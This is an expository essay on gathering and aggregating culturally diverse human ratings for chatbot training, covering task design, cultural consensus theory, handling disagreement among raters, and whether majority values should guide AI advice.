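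Yao and colleagues let each participant choose a topic and then a question within it. They had gathered the questions from real chatbot conversations and earlier datasets, and used language models to remove those that had a factual answer or seemed unrealistic. Before answering, the participant had to give the question a score of at least 4 on each of three points: that it involved values important in their culture, that other cultures would judge it differently, and that people really face it.

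Participants in all four countries often chose questions about family, education, work and life choices. Those in Singapore chose religion and politics about two percentage points more often than the four-country average. The countries differed more clearly within topics, where their participants tended to pick different situations.

However, participants could choose only from questions that remained after the researchers had removed those on which models imitating different cultures gave similar answers. If a situation divides Koreans from their neighbours but the models' answers did not reflect that difference, Korean participants may never have seen it. Asking for distinctive questions also tends to leave out values that a culture shares with others.

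Letting people choose their questions also means that few people answer each one. Re³Culture has 6,402 sets of answers to 4,219 questions, or about 1.5 people per question, which is too few to show how a community divides on most of them. Zhang and colleagues have at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts. A developer can combine the two approaches by asking some members of the community to propose situations, then giving the same set to all the raters.

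### The language of the task

A model's answers can reflect different values in different languages. Some of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave more traditional and survival-minded answers in Hindi than in English. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B emphasised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi. If a developer generates answers separately in each language, raters who read Hindi will be comparing different answers from raters who read English. For their survey, Zhang and colleagues had professional translators translate one set of English answers. They didn't translate a few prompts that would make little sense in other countries, such as one about the SAT, an American college-admissions test.

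Raters might also answer differently in different languages. A bilingual woman might think of her grandmother when she reads a question about marriage in Yoruba, and of her colleagues when she reads it in English. The survey cannot show whether this happens, because Indian participants chose to read in Hindi or English, and people who prefer Hindi probably differ from people who prefer English in schooling, region and much else. A developer can test whether language affects answers by randomly assigning bilingual raters to one language or the other. With about 400 raters in each language, the test would usually detect a difference of ten percentage points.

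For the training data that Zhang and colleagues released, all raters read their instructions and wrote their explanations in English, including those who judged answers in Hindi. A rater who has to translate her reasons may leave out the ones that are hard to put into English.

### Asking raters to think about their own lives

Raters may not think of what they know about a subject while working through a queue of answers. Liu, Samir and colleagues showed their writers pictures of flags and festivals to remind them of home. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) test a more elaborate method, called AXLE, in *Activating the Annotator*. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada, who each judged how harmful ten of 30 short posts were. The posts concerned immigration, religion or gender, and the researchers wrote them to sound harmless to some readers and hostile to others.

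Before judging, 60 participants read about a dispute, such as a boycott of a bakery that celebrates a minority religious holiday. A language model interviewed them for about five turns, then wrote up their replies as a first-person account that they could reread while judging the posts. The other 44 judged the posts without this preparation.

On five-point scales, the interviewed participants rated the posts as more relevant to their identity or experience than the others did (3.35 against 2.94) and more harmful (3.12 against 2.78). The researchers also analysed 240 written explanations and found that 51% of those from interviewed participants drew on the rater's own experience, group or familiarity with such talk, compared with 21% of those from the others. The interview had a larger effect on people whom the researchers had not recruited for direct experience of the subject. Some of them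 drew on their class or the region where they grew up when judging posts about gender.

Participants may infer from the interview what the researchers hope to find. Munir and colleagues reply that steering would have made people agree more, whereas the interviewed group disagreed more. But their measure counts a more even spread of ratings as greater disagreement, and pushing everyone's ratings towards "clearly harmful" could produce the spread they found. Without the interview, 23% of ratings were "not harmful" and 10% were "clearly harmful". With it, both figures were 17%.

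For posts about gender, the average rating hardly changed but disagreement grew, which suggests that the interview brought out different experiences. For posts about religion, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33 with little change in disagreement. People may have noticed hostility they would otherwise have missed, or the interview may have steered them.

Munir and colleagues warn that the written account may pull people towards the model's version of their experience, and that someone could use such a method to manufacture the ratings they want. They tested the method on hate speech, not on preference data. A developer who tries it should interview a random half of the raters and store the two halves' ratings separately. Asking raters a plain question instead, such as whether they have seen a family face this situation, would avoid using the model's account.

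### Rewriting a rating task

Suppose a developer wants to know how Yoruba raters would like a chatbot to advise widows. The first draft of the task is in English and asks which answer better reflects Nigerian values. The user's question is whether family matters more than independence. A model has written two answers separately, and both say that independence matters and that healthy boundaries help everyone. One is twice as long as the other. The developer could repair the task as follows:

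1. Say whose view the rater should give. The new instruction asks which answer she herself would want the widow to receive.
2. Replace the general question with a case. Yoruba widows and their relatives propose one in which a woman lost her husband four months ago. She has a job in Lagos, and his brothers want her and her two children to move into the family house in Ibadan.
3. Widen the answers. The developer asks a model to write four together, and Yoruba speakers rewrite any that sound false. One answer says that the choice is hers. Another advises her to move because the children belong with their father's family. A third suggests that she stay in Lagos but ask a respected elder to speak to the brothers, and the last tells her to decide by her income and the children's schooling.
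4. Make the answers equally good. An editor gives them the same length, warmth and practical detail, and the software shows them in random order.
5. Let raters reject all four and write their own.
6. Ask why. Raters rank up to three reasons from a list that includes values, such as respect for elders, as well as "it was clearer" and "it was more useful".
7. Translate the same four answers and the instructions into Yoruba, accept reasons in either language, and record which language each rater used.
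8. Try the task on 30 people from different parts of the community. If most of those who pick an answer say that it was clearer, the editor should improve the others. If nobody picks an answer, Yoruba speakers should check whether it sounds false before the developer concludes that few people hold that view. An answer that 10% of the community favours still has about a 4% chance of attracting none of the 30.

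## Combining the answers and checking the result

Once the raters have answered, the developer has thousands of judgments, some of which contradict one another. Some contradictions come from mistakes. If one rater says that most people in Ibadan expect a widow to stay indoors for forty days, and another says they don't, one of them is wrong. Other contradictions come from real differences in values, and a method designed to remove mistakes will remove those differences too.

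### Estimating who knows the answer

Anthropologists have a similar problem when their informants disagree, because they often know neither the right answers nor which informants know them. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement. Their approach, cultural consensus theory, assumes that people who know a subject tend to give the same answers, while people who are guessing agree only by chance. Tennis players, for example, should agree more about the rules of tennis than people who have never played.

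For true-or-false questions, an informant's competence D is the probability that she knows the answer to any given question. When she doesn't know, she guesses, and is right half the time. If two informants i and j both know the answer, they always match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. The share of questions on which they match is therefore

M = D_i × D_j + (1 − D_i × D_j) / 2,

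which rearranges to

2M − 1 = D_i × D_j.

The left side is their agreement corrected for guessing, which an anthropologist can calculate without knowing any of the answers.

Suppose Ade, Bola and Kunle each answer 200 questions about what people in their town expect at funerals. Ade and Bola match on 172 of them (86%), Ade and Kunle on 145 (72.5%), and Bola and Kunle on 140 (70%). The corrected agreements are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying Ade's two figures and dividing by the third gives the square of Ade's competence:

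0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81.

Ade's competence is therefore 0.9, which makes Bola's 0.8 and Kunle's 0.5. With more than three informants, the method finds the competences that best fit all the pairs.

The competences then show how much weight each answer deserves. Suppose Bola and Kunle answer "true" to one question and Ade answers "false". Counting lucky guesses, Ade is right 95% of the time, Bola 90% and Kunle 75%. If the correct answer is "true", this pattern has a probability of 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.03375. If it is "false", the probability is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.02375. Starting from even odds,

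P(true) = 0.03375 / (0.03375 + 0.02375) ≈ 59%.

A majority vote would also have chosen "true", but it would have hidden how doubtful that answer is.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. Its estimates of the students' competence correlated at 0.93 with their actual scores. It found the right answer to every question but one, which it got wrong because most of the students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. With answers from only four students, it still got 37 of the 40 questions right. The researchers calculated that nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 could answer at least 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence.

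### When the method fits

Nine raters would cost very little, but the calculation holds only if each question has one correct answer for everyone in the group, informants answer independently, so that they agree only because they know the same things, and each informant is equally competent on every question. Simulations showed, however, that the method tolerates questions of unequal difficulty. Romney and colleagues also exclude "idiosyncratic preferences" and note that preference data need other kinds of models.

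If people share a set of answers, one pattern of agreement should explain several times as much of the variation as the next, and nobody should have a negative competence. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious. The main pattern explained 69% of the variation and the next one 8%, which indicated a shared set of answers. When 23 people said which of the diseases needed hot or cold medicines, the two largest patterns explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative competences. The researchers concluded that the townspeople had no shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

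The theory therefore suits questions about perceived norms, which have one answer, but it can't detect a mistake that most raters share. If the men in Riyadh had all told researchers that their neighbours opposed women's employment, they would have scored as highly competent.

The theory treats dissent on contested values as ignorance, and its check may not reveal this. Suppose ten raters answer 40 questions. They all agree on 32, which concern greetings, food and dress. On the other eight questions, which concern wives' obedience, eight raters answer "true" and two answer "false". Each dissenter matches each member of the majority on 80% of the questions, a corrected agreement of 0.6. The fitted model gives the majority a competence of almost 1 and the dissenters about 0.65. No competence is negative, and the main pattern is more than seven times as large as the next, so the data pass the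 check. The model then gives the majority's view of obedience as the correct answer with near certainty. If the two dissenters were the only wives in the group, the developer would have given less weight to the people who knew most about living under the norm.

Some methods for training AI, such as *RE-PO* (2025), similarly estimate each rater's reliability during training and give unreliable raters less weight. On a dataset with 227 raters, *RE-PO* rated the majority as highly reliable and gave less weight to a sizeable minority. Automatic judges preferred the resulting models. Some raters in the minority were probably careless, but others may have wanted something different from a chatbot.

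A developer can tell careless raters from dissenters by asking the same questions again a few weeks later, since dissenters will mostly repeat their answers while careless raters will contradict themselves. Romney and colleagues cite a study in which Aguaruna informants identified manioc plants twice, and those who agreed most with others also agreed most with themselves. On a question of value, a rater who agrees with herself but not with the majority probably has a different opinion. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version of the theory that allows for more than one set of correct answers. This would help with the two wives, provided the developer had recruited enough people like them to form a recognisable group.

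A person's competence score also depends on who else is in the sample. In *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, Aunger (1999) applied the method to reports from 450 people in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about which foods they avoided. Changing the people, the questions or the coding of answers produced significantly different sets of supposedly shared beliefs. Random samples from a single ethnic group varied almost as much as samples from different ethnic groups. The people with high competence scores were not the most educated, the most intelligent or the recognised keepers of traditional knowledge. Aunger deliberately made choices that the method's users would normally avoid, so the results may exaggerate how unstable the method is in ordinary use, but they are still evidence against treating a high score as proof of authority.

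Results from language models are another reason to treat competence scores with caution. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used the theory to compare ten models with World Values Survey respondents in ten countries. On some subjects, models scored higher than the respondents. Pothugunta and Lalor think this is because the models agreed more closely with the majority's answers, not because they knew the culture better.

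### Majority votes, full distributions and separate groups

Suppose 200 women and 200 men choose among the four answers to the widow in Lagos whose late husband's brothers want her to move to Ibadan. The figures below are invented.

| Answer | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice is hers | 46% | 22% | 34% |
| Move to Ibadan | 16% | 44% | 30% |
| Stay, and ask an elder to speak to the brothers | 28% | 24% | 26% |
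| Decide by income and the children's schooling | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the developer keeps only the most popular answer, the chatbot learns that the choice is hers, although 66% of the raters chose something else. The full distribution shows that no answer has a majority, but only separate results for women and men show how far the two groups disagree.

Counting only first choices can also hide compromises. The raters who chose "the choice is hers" and those who chose "move to Ibadan" might all rank asking an elder second. If so, asking an elder would beat "the choice is hers" by at least 56% to 34%, and "move to Ibadan" by at least 60% to 30%, despite coming third in the table. A developer can find such compromises by having raters rank all four answers.

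Results by group can reveal disagreement, but they are a poor guide to what one user wants. A chatbot that gave every woman the women's favourite answer would give 54% of them something they hadn't chosen. Group results can also hide divisions within a group, such as between widows and married women.

Aunger recommends describing a group by its whole range of values instead of a single one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) likewise argues for releasing each rater's judgments, and compares this to courts that decide by majority vote but publish the dissenting opinions. The comparison fits because a chatbot sometimes has to give one answer, as a court has to give one ruling. Publishing the dissent lets others challenge the decision later.

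Storing the distribution doesn't ensure that the chatbot will reflect it, because standard training can turn a moderate majority into near-uniform answers. A developer could instead use the distribution to teach the chatbot to describe the main views, or to ask the widow what matters most to her. Developers can't rely on models to fill in a missing distribution. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on data from 6,919 Reddit communities. The best model identified a community's favourite reply only 40% of the time, usually from about four options, and models had even more difficulty predicting how opinion was spread. They also did worse on small communities. Small cultures are likely to pose the same difficulty, although Reddit groups aren't cultures.

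### Does keeping disagreement improve training?

Ali and colleagues tested several ways of handling disagreement among raters in their study of gender-related prompts. On average, about three people had rated each of 1,761 answers for toxicity on a five-point scale. Across all the qualities they rated, people disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimization. They compared the toxicity of the trained models' answers with that of answers from models without this training.

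| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority rating (0.242 / 0.158 ≈ 1.53). Averaging the ratings did almost as well, even though it also leaves one number per answer and discards the record of who disagreed. The advantage over the majority rating may therefore come mainly from keeping the strength of people's reactions. If two raters give an answer 2 for toxicity and one gives it 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3, so only the average reflects the strong objection. In another of the team's experiments, training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than training on the same ratings converted to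 "agree" or "disagree", which fits this explanation.

The amount of data may also matter. Keeping every rating preserves 5,475 judgments, while keeping only unanimous answers would leave about 260 answers. The smaller dataset could explain much of the poor result from requiring full agreement, but not why averaging beat the majority rating, since both methods leave one rating per answer.

GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, and two human experts checked 50 responses, with 85% agreement. Nobody asked the original raters whether the new answers suited them, so the experiment shows that majority voting weakened training against toxicity, but not that preserving disagreement made the models more acceptable to the minority. It also covered only one subject in two Western countries. On a question such as where a widow should live, there is no outcome like lower toxicity that everyone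 would count as an improvement.

### Items that only one group finds unsafe

A majority vote on safety can let through an insult aimed at a minority, so Saakyan and colleagues devised a cultural sensitivity score to find items that only one group considers unsafe. Their groups are the four quarters of the Inglehart-Welzel map.

For each group, they estimate H, the probability that more than half of the people it represents would call the item unsafe. They begin by treating every possible share as equally likely, then update on the ratings. The score for group q is

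S_q = H_q × (1 − H_r) × (1 − H_s) × …,

where r, s and so on are the other groups that rated the item. It is the probability that most of group q would consider the item unsafe while most of every other group would consider it safe. The researchers call an item culturally sensitive if the score is above 0.5 for exactly one group. They include a group only if it supplied at least three ratings and its raters were not all of one gender or one age group. They applied the same rule to ethnicity in only two of the six datasets they scored.

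One of their examples is a social media post that calls the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asks how many more decades it will take to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular countries that emphasise self-expression considered it harmful. All five from traditional countries that emphasise self-expression did. For the eight, H = (1/2)⁹ ≈ 0.002. For the five, H = 1 − (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.984. If only those two groups rated the post, the score for the traditional group is

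0.984 × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.98.

A majority vote of all 13 would have classified the post as safe by eight to five.

The score exceeded 0.5 for roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined, including 10.9% of the 4,453 usable items in the largest. At a stricter threshold of 0.7, the overall rate fell to about 3%.

Some of the 10% may be due to chance. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups would call an item unsafe, and eight people from each group rate it. In about 21% of such cases, the two samples will differ enough to push one group's score above 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, this falls to about 6%. This rarely happens with items that almost everyone considers safe, so the overall effect depends on how many items are borderline. A developer should treat a score between 0.5 and 0.7 as a reason to collect more ratings.

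The score can also miss disagreements. An item that two groups consider unsafe and two consider safe won't qualify, and neither will one that offends a minority within a country, such as a caste insult. But the formula works for any groups with enough raters, so a developer could apply it to caste, region or religion, or compare home-educated raters with insiders educated abroad.

A high score justifies reviewing an item but not banning it. A chatbot that refused to write anything that most people in any group found offensive could hardly criticise a church, a government or a custom.

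### Checking the finished data

The most useful outside check is a representative survey. A developer can copy about ten questions word for word from the World Values Survey into the rating task and compare the answers with the survey's results for the same country. If 48% of 200 raters say children should learn obedience, and 70% of the survey's respondents say so, the difference is far larger than the roughly seven points that chance would explain. The developer can then recruit the kinds of people who are missing or, if a few have taken part, give their answers more weight.

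The developer should also check whether raters agree with each other about as much as people in the culture do. Pothugunta and Lalor made this comparison between language models and people, and the same method would work for raters. On perceptions of corruption, the models' consensus answers matched people's on at least 80% of the questions. But the models' main pattern explained 12 to 23 percentage points more of the variation than people's did, so their answers were more uniform. A pool of raters could similarly have the right average but be too uniform if the developer recruited only moderate city graduates. Even a good match on both measures isn't enough, because Yao and colleagues found that people's general values only weakly predicted their priorities in concrete cases.

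The developer should report results for insiders educated abroad on their own line. In the earlier example about whether a widow may live alone, 70% of 160 raters educated abroad and 40% of 40 home-educated raters preferred to leave the choice to her. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 13 to 47 points. The groups clearly differ, although 40 people are too few to show which answer most home-educated people prefer. The developer should report current residence separately, so that readers can tell a graduate who returned to Lagos from a nurse who left at age 40. The report should also list the subjects on which the groups agree, because the raters' group matters less there.

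Others can check such claims only if the developer publishes where the raters had lived and studied, how it found them, which languages they used and how many people it excluded. Ali and colleagues report, for instance, that they removed about 25% of the people they recruited, including some who gave the same rating to every quality of an answer. Such people may be careless, but a few may have meant those ratings, and readers can judge the exclusion rule only if they know about it. To protect the raters' privacy, the developer can publish broad categories and let outside researchers study the full records under a confidentiality agreement.

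Finally, the community should be able to contest the result. People can't easily object to a table of scores, so the developer should also publish examples of what the trained chatbot tells users, in the community's languages. Anyone who objects should get an answer within a fixed time from someone who didn't run the data collection. The developer should be ready to rewrite questions, collect more ratings or stop describing the data as the community's values. It should also publish the objections it rejects.

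The people who object most may be those with the most influence. If a council of elders complains that the chatbot tells widows they have a choice, the elders disagree with the answer, but the data may still be right. The developer can put the disputed answers to a new random sample of members that includes widows. A sample can't settle a complaint that the chatbot repeats a restricted story, because the community's keepers have the standing to decide whether the story may be shared.

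### From what a culture values to what an AI should do

Suppose the data pass every check. The developer still needs a further premise before training on them:

1. Most members of this community believe that a young woman should marry the man her elders choose.
2. A chatbot should advise people from a community according to what most of its members value.
3. Therefore the chatbot should advise her to marry him.

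Ratings can support only the first claim. The second is a moral claim about AI, and the developer has to defend it separately.

One argument for following local values is that the alternative isn't neutral. Zhang and colleagues found that models' ordinary answers were mostly secular and self-expressive, so a developer who ignores local values will usually be exporting someone else's. People who live with a chatbot's influence also have a stronger claim to shape it than a company abroad does. And local values often reflect the consequences people face where they live. A widow who defies her husband's brothers may lose the only people who would pay her children's school fees, and someone writing advice in California might not consider that.

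Value pluralism also offers some support. Ali and colleagues cite the philosopher Isaiah Berlin for the view that conflicting values can be valid without a single correct ranking. If so, one community can put family before independence and another can do the opposite without either being mistaken. But pluralism doesn't make every ranking acceptable. It also applies within communities, so on this view the young woman can reasonably rank family and independence differently from her elders.

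The strongest objection to training on the majority's answers is that a chatbot advises individuals, and a majority has no more right than the elders to decide whom the young woman marries. Such training also treats the community as having a single set of values, which is what Narayan calls the package picture. A chatbot that repeats one view to millions of people can make that view seem more widely held than it is.

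Limits based on rights would deal with the worst cases. The developer could follow measured values on most subjects but never let them justify helping someone force a marriage or threaten a person who leaves a religion, or hiding from a user that she has a legal choice. The usual training formula has no term for rights, so if 80% of raters prefer an answer that tells the uncles how to put pressure on their niece, that answer gets the higher score. The developer therefore has to apply the limits separately, by removing such comparisons before training or adding a rule that overrides the scores.

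Critics can reply, in the spirit of the Bangkok Declaration, that the list of rights is one more set of values and that outsiders shouldn't impose their version of it. This is a good reason to keep the list short and limited to serious harm, but a weaker reason to have no list, because the people the limits protect belong to the community too. Some of them defend the same rights from local principles, as Sen and Kim did. A developer who sets no limits also makes a moral choice, which is to let the majority decide what happens to everyone else.

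Another approach is to choose the values through a fair procedure. Ali and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the central difficulty is finding fair ways to decide whose values matter. One example is the panel of Americans whose 75 principles Sana and colleagues used. Unlike raters working alone, members of such a panel can hear from widows and elders, question each other and change their minds. They can also consider what a chatbot should do when its users disagree, which raters are never asked when they compare single answers. A method called Constitutional AI, by contrast, uses principles written in advance to guide the training. Ali and colleagues object that this bypasses people's disagreements and may impose a narrow set of values.

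Procedures still need limits. A panel chosen by lottery can still vote to sacrifice a minority, and somebody has to decide who may take part, as the Martinez children's exclusion shows. Letting each user choose the values a chatbot follows would respect individuals better than any majority could, but it would also let the uncles choose a chatbot that helps them.

These arguments favour giving measured values the most influence where mistakes are easy to undo and mainly affect the user, for example in how a chatbot expresses sympathy, which considerations it mentions first and what it assumes about family life. They should have the least influence where following them would take a choice away from someone else. Between these extremes, the chatbot can tell the young woman what her elders are likely to expect, how opinion in her community is divided and what she might lose by refusing, then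 help with whichever decision she makes. The developer should publish its limits and the reasons for them separately from the ratings, so that nobody mistakes a company's decision for the community's opinion.
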